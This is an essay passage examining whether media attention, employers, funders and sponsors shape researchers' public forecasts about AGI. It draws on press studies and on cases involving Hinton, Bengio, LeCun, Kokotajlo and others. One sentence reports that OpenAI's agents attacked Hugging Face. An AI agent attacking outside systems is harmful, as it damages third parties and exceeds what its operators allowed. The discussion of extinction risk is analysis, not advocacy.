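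Vicsek and colleagues found few grand predictions, which usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone in industry. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and the articles that used them tended to criticise them. Predicting AGI doesn't seem to have been an easy way for an American professor to get into a leading newspaper just before ChatGPT's release, though perhaps few professors had tried.

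The number of articles on AI in these newspapers rose sharply in 2023. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, closely read 86 *New York Times* articles on chatbots from November 2022 to August 2024, along with company websites and the public statements of 17 prominent figures. He argues that the coverage swung between salvation and doom, and that both kept people reading. The tone of the coverage was sometimes more excited than that of the people interviewed. Headlines described an AI "arms race", while Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him.

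Bareis selected 17 influential people who referred to one another, rather than counting who was quoted. Only four are known mainly as academics: Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bareis also claims that people who hype technology don't care whether what they say is true. He can't establish that by reading what they published, and some of the 17 may have believed everything they said.

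Other researchers have found the press less gullible. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the *New York Times* and leading newspapers in the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The reporting showed some fascination with systems like ChatGPT but was more nuanced and critical than earlier researchers had assumed. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which used a language model to label news stories as positive, negative or neutral about AI, describes a "cautionary bias" in North American news.

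The disagreement is partly about the definition of hype. Bareis counts a warning that AI could end civilisation as hype, because it makes the technology sound powerful. Vicsek and colleagues reserve the term for very positive expectations. A professor's 2023 warning of extinction would therefore count as hype for Bareis but as caution for Vicsek and colleagues.

CARMA, a company that monitors media coverage for clients, found that chief executives made up almost half of all commentators on AI but were among the least trusted. Academics were the most trusted, and their tone was often critical. Sceptical professors may therefore get less media attention than executives even when the public trusts them more.

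In September 2026, critics of the AI industry complained again about how the media treat its insiders, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. A commentary in Prospect argued that journalists had assumed that the people making the technology must know best. It quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who said that news outlets treat insiders as experts whether they promote AI or fear it, while critics are ignored or put in a "sceptics box". A researcher who reliably plays the sceptic may still get regular calls from journalists, but only to give the opposing view.

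Nobody seems to have published a count of who gets quoted in stories about AGI specifically, even for 2025 and 2026, when the term was common. Such a count could at least show whether reporters quote professors with extreme forecasts more often than others.

### Choosing bold speakers and making speakers bolder

Reporters who prefer extreme forecasts could fill newspapers with them just by calling professors who already make them, which would be a selection effect. There would be an incentive effect only if professors noticed who gets called and made their own statements more extreme in response, as the model of a publicity contest predicts.

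The British journalists who talked to Brennen and colleagues mostly described how reporters select sources and subjects, and boldness was only one factor. A reporter on a deadline goes back to a source who has already supplied a quick, usable quote. One journalist said that reporters may stick for too long with someone who speaks well and has "a plausible manner". Some reporters take quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, so one appearance can turn into several. Reporters at tabloids and online outlets often have traffic targets too, which push them towards subjects that have drawn readers before.

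Reporters' habit of quoting people who have already been quoted could by itself produce much of the concentration that Brennen and colleagues found. In a simple model, two equally good professors start with one newspaper quote each, and every later reporter picks between them at random, with probability equal to each professor's share of the quotes so far. By the time they have 100 quotes between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so there is about a one in five chance that one of them has at least 90. She may have pulled ahead just because a reporter called her early, without being bolder, better informed or backed by a company.

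Bengio's record also suggests that reporters were more interested in him than in a particular message. In the decade that Dandurand and colleagues studied, the Canadian press used him as an expert who favoured developing AI. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the press covered his warnings widely. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports complaints from prominent people in the field that he and Hinton use their "formidable pulpits" almost solely to preach about existential danger. A researcher without his reputation might have needed a dramatic warning to get any coverage.

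Academics also select themselves for media coverage, because some seek out journalists and others avoid them. Kate Devlin of King's College London told Brennen and colleagues that she wanted to "myth-bust". David Hogg, a professor at Leeds, wanted to explain what AI could and couldn't do. If academics talk to the press because exaggeration irritates them, those who do so will sound more sceptical than their colleagues, even though nobody has rewarded them for being sceptical.

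A study testing whether media attention makes researchers bolder would need to compare their public statements before and after their first burst of coverage, as a study of funding would compare statements before and after a grant. The existing content analyses record who appeared in the news, so they can't show how those people would have spoken without the coverage.

### Whether publicity brings citations

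Researchers have a reason to seek media attention only if they benefit from it. Citations are the easiest benefit to measure, and findings conflict on how media attention affects them.

In 1991, David Phillips and colleagues reported that *New England Journal of Medicine* papers covered by the *New York Times* received 73% more citations in the first year than similar papers the newspaper had not covered. The publicity itself seems to have caused the gain. For twelve weeks in 1978, a strike stopped the newspaper from reaching readers while its staff went on compiling an edition for the record, and papers covered only in that edition gained no extra citations. If the journalists had merely been good at spotting important research, those papers should have been cited more too. However, the strike provided few papers to compare, and doctors in 1978 had no search engines and depended more on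 newspapers.

Weissburg and colleagues found that AI papers shared by two influencers, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, had two to three times the median citations of matched papers. Both men go through the many new AI papers each day and pick some to share with their followers. If they choose well, many of those papers would have done well anyway, and the researchers had no natural experiment, such as a newspaper strike, to separate the effect of sharing from the effect of selection.

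In an experiment published in 2024, Trevor Branch and ten other scientists with large Twitter followings removed this judgement by choosing papers at random. They randomly selected five papers from the same month of the same journal, then randomly picked one to tweet about and left the other four as controls. They did this ten times for each of 11 life sciences journals, for a total of 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls. Immediately after the tweets, people downloaded the tweeted papers roughly three times as often as the controls. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but both differences could easily have been due to chance.

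Influencers' choice of better papers could explain the difference in citations that Weissburg and colleagues found. Branch and colleagues ruled out this explanation in their experiment by choosing at random which papers got attention. If a tweet from a popular account adds only about 10% to a paper's citations, then most of the difference that Weissburg and colleagues found came from influencers choosing better papers.

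But the studies also tested different kinds of attention. A single tweet from a biologist brings little publicity compared with an article in the *New York Times*. The two AI accounts may have more influence in their field than any biologist has in biology, because machine-learning researchers face more new papers than they can read and some rely on other people to choose which to read. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because citation counts vary so much that a real gain of 10% is hard to distinguish from chance with 110 tweeted papers.

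In 2021 Jessica Luc and colleagues reported another randomised trial, which did find a benefit. Of 112 papers on heart and lung surgery, those that a network of surgeons had promoted on Twitter gained more citations over the following year. The promotion was more concentrated than in Branch and colleagues' experiment, since several surgeons with followers in the same specialty shared each paper. The benefit may depend on whether a few hundred people in the paper's field see the tweet.

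These studies all measured what happens to papers, but a professor who gives a reporter her opinion of AGI usually isn't promoting a paper. Brennen and colleagues suggest that news coverage could lead to company jobs, which would be a much larger reward than a few extra citations, but nobody has tested this.

### Whether exaggeration earns coverage

Press officers often write a first version of the story before any reporter sees it. In a 2014 study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. Forty per cent of the releases gave more direct advice than the paper did, and 33% made a stronger claim about cause and effect. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the resulting news stories did so too, compared with 18% when the release hadn't.

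Journalists had therefore been blamed for exaggerations that came from scientists' own employers. As in the team's later work on health news, exaggerated releases didn't clearly get more coverage than the others. But press officers may exaggerate most when a study is dull. If so, the exaggerated releases might have got even less coverage had they been accurate, and a simple comparison would hide any benefit of exaggerating.

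In 2019, Rachel Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nine press offices at universities, journals and funders, using 312 press releases about health research. They randomly assigned each release to receive one of two changes, both or neither. The first change matched the headline and main claims to the evidence, with strong wording for experiments and cautious wording for studies that had found only a correlation. The second added an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect.

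Caution in press releases didn't appear to reduce news coverage. News outlets picked up 55% of the releases assigned to matched claims and 55% of the rest. They picked up 53% of those assigned an explicit statement and 56% of the others, a difference that Adams and colleagues did not consider evidence of reduced coverage.

Press officers could reject the suggested changes, and some wrote cautiously without being asked, so the groups differed less than intended. Coverage was higher among the releases that actually carried a statement about cause and effect, at 66% compared with 52%. But press officers had partly decided which releases carried one, and they may have been more willing to add it to strong studies, so this difference is weaker evidence than the near-equal figures from the random assignment.

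This trial is encouraging for scientists who believe they have to exaggerate to get noticed, but it may not apply to AGI. A health story is still worth reporting when "prevents" becomes "is linked to", because readers still learn that coffee has some connection to their hearts. If a researcher removes the date and the confidence from "AGI will arrive by 2030", there is little left to report. Reporters may still care a great deal about how dramatic an AGI prediction is, even if they don't care how strongly a health claim is worded.

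Wilson recommends that language researchers talk to journalists about technologies that took decades to mature and now work without attracting much attention, such as spam filters and searchable archives of old texts. He thinks this would help the individual researcher as well as the field. He may be right, but he hasn't tested the idea, and a reporter writing about AGI might leave out such examples.

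Adams and colleagues' trial would be easy to adapt to AGI. Universities could prepare two accurate press releases for each new AI paper, one that mentions AGI and one that doesn't, and send out one at random. If the releases that mentioned AGI got much more coverage, researchers would have a measurable incentive to bring it up.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper of more than 150 pages. They had been testing an early version of the model before its public release, and they wrote that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. One of them, Eric Horvitz, is among the 17 figures on Bareis's list.

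The evidence in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" consisted largely of problems the researchers had made up. They asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in a programming language for technical diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested spreading the eggs out in a square on the book and placing the laptop on top. They also reported failures, such as GPT-4 answering 88 when asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, which is 92. They noted that it was poor at planning ahead and didn't learn from experience, although both abilities were part of the definition of intelligence they had started from.

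The press paid more attention to the claim in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that GPT-4 showed early signs of AGI than to the arithmetic errors the paper reported. In May 2023, the *New York Times* ran a long article with a headline about signs of human reasoning, and it opened with the paper's egg-stacking puzzle. The article reported that Microsoft had reorganised parts of its research labs to explore AGI, and that Sébastien Bubeck, who led the study, would run one of the new groups. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so the claim also suited his employer.

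Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told the newspaper that the paper was an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into P.R. pitches". He pointed out that the Microsoft team had called its own approach subjective and informal. Gary Marcus objected that outsiders couldn't examine GPT-4's training data, so they couldn't tell whether the model had solved a new problem or had been trained on a similar one.

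Bubeck and colleagues had anticipated part of this in the paper. They didn't know everything in the training data either, so they invented new problems in case the model had seen every existing benchmark. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't address the complaint about access, since other scientists couldn't repeat the tests on the same early version of the model. Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research and co-authored the paper, told the *New York Times* that he had begun as a sceptic. If so, what he saw of the model may have changed his mind, though he worked for a company that would profit if he was right.

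Nobody can say how much attention the paper's bold main title added. GPT-4 was already among the most discussed technologies in the world, and almost nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft had spent months with it. The paper would have got plenty of attention in March 2023 under its subtitle alone, *Early Experiments with GPT-4*. The paper's careful passages did little to calm the argument, which resumed in *Nature* in 2026 over much stronger systems.

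### Paying for the message

Some organisations bypass journalists and pay people who have their own audiences. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, started a Digital Media Accelerator to fund creators who make videos, podcasts and other material about AI and its risks. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has sponsored YouTube videos.

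Supporters of faster AI development have also spent heavily on persuasion. Leading the Future, an American political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. An allied group, Build American AI, later announced a $10 million advertising campaign.

Sponsors, like research funders, may simply pick people who already agree with them. Viewers can't easily tell whether a creator held an opinion before being sponsored. American advertising rules require creators to disclose payment for praising a product, but it is less clear how they apply to an opinion about whether AI will kill everyone.

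Funders may also reward attention directly. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared AI safety channels by minutes watched per dollar spent, adjusted for the quality of the audience and the message. This is a sensible guide for spending a communications budget. But if grants followed such a ranking, a creator who calmly explained that experts disagree could lose funding to one who kept people watching by predicting a frighteningly early date for AGI, unless the quality adjustment offset the difference in viewing time.

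Most of these creators aren't researchers, so payments to them don't show why a particular professor predicts or dismisses AGI. But professors appear on their channels as guests, and a creator with a grant to warn about superintelligence has little reason to invite a professor who thinks it is a century away.

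## Cases of researchers whose jobs, funding or views changed

A few researchers are famous enough that readers can compare what they said about AGI before and after their circumstances changed. Their employers are public knowledge, and reporters have recorded their opinions for a decade or more. If a researcher's opinion changed before the job did, or never changed, the employer is a less likely explanation for it.

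Most of these people have talked about the danger of AI as well as when AGI will arrive. An employer may care a lot about one of these topics and hardly at all about the other.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it paid a reported $44 million for the company he had founded with two of his students (Fortune, 2023). He stayed for ten years. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* published an interview about his resignation. In it, DW reported, he said he used to think that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and that he obviously no longer thought so.

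Geoffrey Hinton changed his forecast for general-purpose AI and announced it while he still worked at Google, so the dates don't fit the idea that he spoke up only once his salary stopped. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* places his change of mind in 2022. In March 2023, before he resigned, he told CBS News that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less.

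Leaving Google seems to have made Geoffrey Hinton freer to talk about AI's dangers. When CBS asked him before he left whether AI might wipe out humanity, he said it wasn't inconceivable and that this was all he would say. He said much more after resigning. In a tweet quoted in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, he explained that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". He comes close to admitting that his job influenced his public statements, though by leading him to hold things back rather than to say things he didn't believe. He didn't claim that anyone at Google had told him to keep quiet, and he added that the company had acted very responsibly.

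Geoffrey Hinton had other reasons to leave Google. According to TechPowerUp, he told the BBC that at 75 it was time to retire, and that his praise of Google would be more credible if he didn't work there. He was also freer to speak frankly than a junior engineer would have been.

In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, Prospect reported. He has been consistent for more than three years. But he is now famous for his warnings and would lose something by recanting, so his consistency doesn't show whether that influences what he says.

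### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio's case is easier to read because he was a professor at the University of Montreal before, during and after his change of mind.

In January 2016 he told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that some people were "grossly overestimating" progress in AI. He said companies liked to claim that AI was almost here and that they would deliver it, but that it didn't work like that. He was more worried about military misuse, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over. He thought people underestimated how much more science the field needed, and his example was unsupervised learning (learning without labelled examples), which his own lab was working on and which he said had no short-term applications. He may have been right, but this position also suited him slightly, because a professor who needs money for basic research has good reason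 to say that the research isn't finished.

By August 2023, Yoshua Bengio had moved from expecting human-level AI in "decades to centuries" to expecting it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he explained that when ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it handled language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, probably from more computing power and more or better data rather than any new principle. TIME reports that his first reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral" and that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

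He had also spent more than two years on his own training method, which he thought might supply the reasoning ability these systems still lacked. I'm a little cautious about that part of the explanation because it bases his forecast on his own invention.

His explanation for not worrying sooner has little to do with funding. In 2019 he read a draft of a book by Stuart Russell about losing control of superhuman AI. He followed the argument but carried on as before, because human-level AI seemed distant and the systems in his lab seemed weak. He was glad that somebody was studying the danger, but he also admits to "looking the other way". He argues that researchers want to believe their work does good and find it painful to consider that it might be destructive, so they reach for reassuring arguments. This motive doesn't depend on funding, and a professor with a permanent job and no shares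 would feel it as strongly as a company employee. That weakens comparisons that treat university researchers as disinterested.

Bengio is also describing a view he has since given up, and people who change their minds tend to remember their old opinions as blindness. Someone less convinced of his new view could say that he read the evidence available in 2016 correctly. The change may also have been more gradual than he remembers. A doctoral student in his lab wrote in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a forum thread about the 2016 interview, that Bengio had already shifted on long-term risk, as had LeCun.

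Fortune (2023) mentioned that Bengio had once advised Microsoft and had collaborated with IBM, but it is hard to see how either tie would have pushed him towards alarm. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, with about $30 million from donors including philanthropies concerned about extinction. The money arrived two years after he changed his mind, so the donors probably chose him for his opinion. He would have more to lose now than in 2023 if he returned to his earlier estimate of "decades to centuries".

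Headlines can also mislead anyone comparing his earlier and later statements. On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. Fortune does quote him saying "You could say I feel lost", but he was describing how hard the moment was for people in the field, and he immediately added that one has to keep going.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun has long maintained that AI is no threat to human existence and that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. Meta had reason to like the first view and dislike the second.

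In January 2015, when Yann LeCun ran AI research at Facebook (now Meta), he and Yoshua Bengio both played down superintelligence in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*. At an event Meta organised in Paris in 2023, LeCun called talk of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. Meta was giving its language models away to researchers, and rules inspired by fear of extinction could have stopped it. But LeCun had been unworried eight years earlier, before Meta had any such models to protect, and he is still unworried now that he has left the company.

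LeCun's criticism of language models became awkward for Meta, particularly after June 2025, when it hired Alexandr Wang as part of a $14 billion deal and put him in charge of its most advanced models. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes an interview LeCun gave the *Financial Times* as he left Meta. He said he was sure that many people there, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop saying publicly that language models were a dead end for reaching superintelligence. He said his scientific integrity didn't allow that, and that staying had become "politically difficult".

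So for some time he publicly contradicted his employer's strategy, which the simplest theory of company incentives would not predict. His Turing Award and his chair at New York University probably helped. His remarks also promoted his own part of the company. He had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first one, and had been developing a rival approach that learns from video how the physical world behaves.

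Smith (2025) reported on 11 November that LeCun planned to leave and launch a start-up. He is now executive chairman of that company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and still a professor (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). The company is betting on the video approach, and LeCun's low opinion of language models, which once annoyed his employer, now helps him raise money. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the company's value at $3 billion in Astral Codex Ten.

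LeCun's opinion hasn't changed. The *New York Times*, quoted in New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026), wrote that he had become "increasingly vocal" since leaving Meta about something he had argued for years. He may have been holding back at Meta, he may be advertising now, or reporters may have called him more often because his departure was news. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) then publicised the interview. Nobody has counted his statements before and after he left, and any of these explanations would produce the same headlines.

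As he was leaving Meta, he also told the *Financial Times* that the published results of Llama 4, a language model released in April 2025, were "fudged a little bit" by Meta's team, which used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. Outsiders had noticed this almost immediately. As with Hinton, the job may have kept him quiet about some things more than it changed his views.

Around 2015, Hinton worked for Google, Bengio for a university and LeCun for Facebook, and all three thought human-level AI was a long way off. By the summer of 2023, Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds, but LeCun had not. Knowing which of them worked for a company wouldn't have helped predict who would change his mind.

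### Speaking at a cost

Many company researchers own shares in their employers, so listeners discount what they say about AI. But when Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in equity, according to Alexander, by refusing to sign a promise not to disparage the company. After press reports about such agreements, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back former employees' shares, so he may not have lost the money, but he refused before he could have known that.

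Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of rapid AI progress in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. He expected powerful AI to arrive soon both before and while he had the shares, and still did when he thought he was giving them up. He now runs a non-profit that warns about AI, and Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%.

Jacob Coxon, who was 27 and had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. Coxon was hardly a public figure before then, so there are few earlier public statements to compare with his resignation post.

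Giving up money to say something is good evidence that a person believes it, though not that the belief is correct. The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks, because someone who thinks everybody will probably be dead in ten years has less reason to value a pension. Both men gained an audience, but a person who only wanted attention could have got it while giving up less.

Coxon also wrote in his post that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he is right, the warnings aren't a sales pitch that staff privately disbelieve. He had worked at two of the companies and was in a position to know, although he may mostly have been describing the colleagues he spent time with.

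However, resignations give a skewed picture of opinion inside companies. An employee who privately concludes that AGI is 40 years away has no reason to give up her shares to say so, and would do better financially by keeping quiet and selling them.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived, and Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied that it hadn't. Nobody on either side had just changed jobs, so we can compare what each side could gain but not their views before and after a move.

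Chen and colleagues rested part of their case on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In the longer version of their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that chatbots have passed by exploiting gullible judges, and that developers increasingly train their systems on the benchmarks or on data that closely resembles them. They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, and can do it with photographs they have never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason as we do. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. (That is itself a forecast, and he first published it in 2024, so it is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.)

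The two sides could agree about every test result and still disagree about AGI. Chen and colleagues treat good performance across many tasks as general intelligence. Their critics think general intelligence would produce such performance, but that other things can too. The critics want reliability in unfamiliar situations, which they say was central to the term's original meaning.

Chen and colleagues gained a prominent article and some help from their university's press office. Companies that have promised investors AGI may also be pleased when professors announce it, but there is no public evidence that any company rewarded the group.

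Their critics had something to gain as well. The reply cites a study by some of its own authors to show that models and people reach similar verdicts in different ways. It also uses "epistemia", a word they coined for the problem. If the word catches on, other researchers will cite them for it. Marcus says he described some of the faults of today's models in an analysis he published in 1998. Conceding that AGI had arrived would embarrass him more than almost anyone else in the field. His consistency could reflect sincere belief, a wish to protect his reputation, or both.

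Marcus is also closer to the people he argues with than his reputation suggests. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he wrote in 2026 that even if society has 10 to 20 years to prepare for AGI, "it's not a lot". That would put AGI between 2036 and 2046, though he wasn't quite committing himself to a date. In 2023, Bengio gave a range of 2028 to 2043. The two ranges overlap by seven years, but a newspaper could easily present the men as opponents.

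### The letter to Ursula von der Leyen

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told an EU budget conference that AI might approach human reasoning as early as 2026, rather than around 2050 as people had once thought. That November, a group of scientists published a letter asking her to withdraw the statement. They objected that it relied on claims by the heads of AI companies, who profit when governments believe them.

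Von der Leyen was talking about how Europe should spend its money, and a technology expected next year makes a better case for spending than one expected in 2050. The scientists could gain too, since academics who persuade the Commission to stop taking its forecasts from chief executives may hope it will ask academics instead. Researchers who study AI's present harms also compete for attention with predictions of human-level machines.

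The Commission pays for much European research, so the signatories risked displeasing a funder by contradicting its president. The risk was probably small, since expert reviewers assess the grant applications and nobody stands out much in a long list of names. A joint letter also solves the problem Kuran described, in which each person waits for others to speak first.

The complaint was about the evidence for the forecast, so a scientist could sign such a letter and still think the forecast might well come true. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and the forecast now looks better. The phrase "approach human reasoning" is vague enough that both sides can claim they were right.

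### The autumn 2026 argument over motives

Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and co-founded the online course provider Coursera, thinks businesses have strong incentives to stir up fear of AI. In New Delhi, he listed publicity, investment and favourable rules (NDTV Profit, 2026). People talk about a company that says its product could end the world, and investors conclude that the product must be powerful. Frightened regulators may then restrict the free models that undercut companies which have spent billions on their own models. Ng accepted that AI agents need better controls. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and he called this a set of engineering problems like those that aircraft designers have gradually solved.

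Other prominent people agreed with some of this. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, said some of the companies' alarm could be marketing before they sell shares to the public. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, called the warnings "made up". He has also said that AGI has arrived, and he benefits if customers believe AI is both very powerful and safe.

Alexander called the same charges "clearly false", though he was answering "cynical commentators" in general rather than Ng. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be incredibly stupid.

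His evidence about outside experts is decent but imprecise. He presents Hinton as unaffiliated with any big AI company, though Hinton worked at Google for ten years before resigning. He also says Bengio expressed regret for his life's work, which is very close to the headline that Bengio disowned. The survey he cites finds widespread concern among researchers, most of them academics, but it doesn't show that academics are as worried as company staff. Still, Ng's three motives don't apply to a professor with no shares, and many such professors are worried. Some have grants from philanthropists who share their fears, but Bengio changed his mind before he had LawZero to fund.

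The early statements are stronger evidence. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and asked governments to regulate it. Neither man then had an AI model to sell or competitors to shut out. Elon Musk is a weaker example because he had invested in the AI start-up Vicarious when he warned in 2014 that researchers were "summoning the demon", although Alexander says he had no business ventures in AI at the time. Musk told CNBC that he invested to keep an eye on the technology, not to make a return.

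So the founders didn't invent their fears to impress investors, but they may be an unrepresentative sample. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 capable people in 2013, 50 think that superintelligence is coming and could be catastrophic. Five of those 50 go on to start AI companies, hoping to do it more safely than someone else would, and only two of the other 950 start one. Five of the seven company heads will then have sincerely warned of catastrophe years in advance, although 95% of the original group never believed in it. The founders' agreement with one another would be very weak evidence that they were right.

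An old belief can also become useful later. A founder who has sincerely feared AI since 2013 still has to decide how often to say so, to whom, and whether to say it in the month before a share sale. Altman's requests to government have changed over time. In May 2023 he suggested to the US Senate that powerful models should need a licence. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. That could be an incentive effect, but in the opposite direction from the one Ng describes, since Altman wanted fewer rules once he had more to protect. (Washington had also changed hands in between.)

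Marcus's complaint is similar to Ng's, but Alexander's evidence does not refute it. Marcus thinks that people who warned of imminent AGI, mostly with good intentions, gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and made governments want the technology. If he is right, someone who fears AI and owns no shares in the companies can still make them richer by warning about it. But then nobody can infer a person's motive for giving a warning from its benefit to a company, and Ng's argument depends on that inference. Ng cited no internal documents or admissions.

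Ng would do badly under his own rule, because he teaches people to build things with AI and would probably lose students if they became afraid of it or regulators restricted the free models that beginners use. He too has early statements in his favour. The 2016 forum thread, from when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, already describes him as thinking that human-level AI was ridiculously far away. He therefore probably didn't become sceptical for the sake of his present businesses, though Baidu also sold AI.

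Alexander has a different kind of stake. In 2025 he and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027* with others, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. He would look foolish if the alarm proved to be a marketing trick, and one of the people he cites as evidence is his own collaborator. He makes a good case that the founders' fears are real, but his "clearly false" is stronger than that case supports, because companies can profit from fears their founders sincerely hold.

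### Famous people and chosen examples

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun could say almost anything about AGI without risking their livelihoods. A doctoral student hoping for a job, or an engineer with a mortgage and unvested shares, has more to lose, and reporters seldom record how such people's statements change over the years. Incentives might strongly affect most researchers but barely affect the few whose cases are well documented.

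Writers choose which of these cases to describe, so the published ones may not be representative. Suppose 200 well-known researchers change employers over five years, and 20 of them soon change their minds about AGI for reasons unrelated to the job. By chance, about ten will move towards the opinion that suits the new employer and about ten away from it. A writer who thinks money buys opinions can find ten convincing examples, as can one who thinks scientists are incorruptible. Neither has much reason to mention the 180 researchers who changed jobs and kept saying the same thing.

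Picking people without regard to their opinions doesn't fully solve this. The 2015 Popular Science article said its researchers were chosen for their experience in machine learning, not for anything they had published about superintelligence. It concluded that real AI researchers weren't worried about superintelligence, and Bengio had the most to say. In 2026 Alexander cited Bengio as evidence that independent experts are worried.
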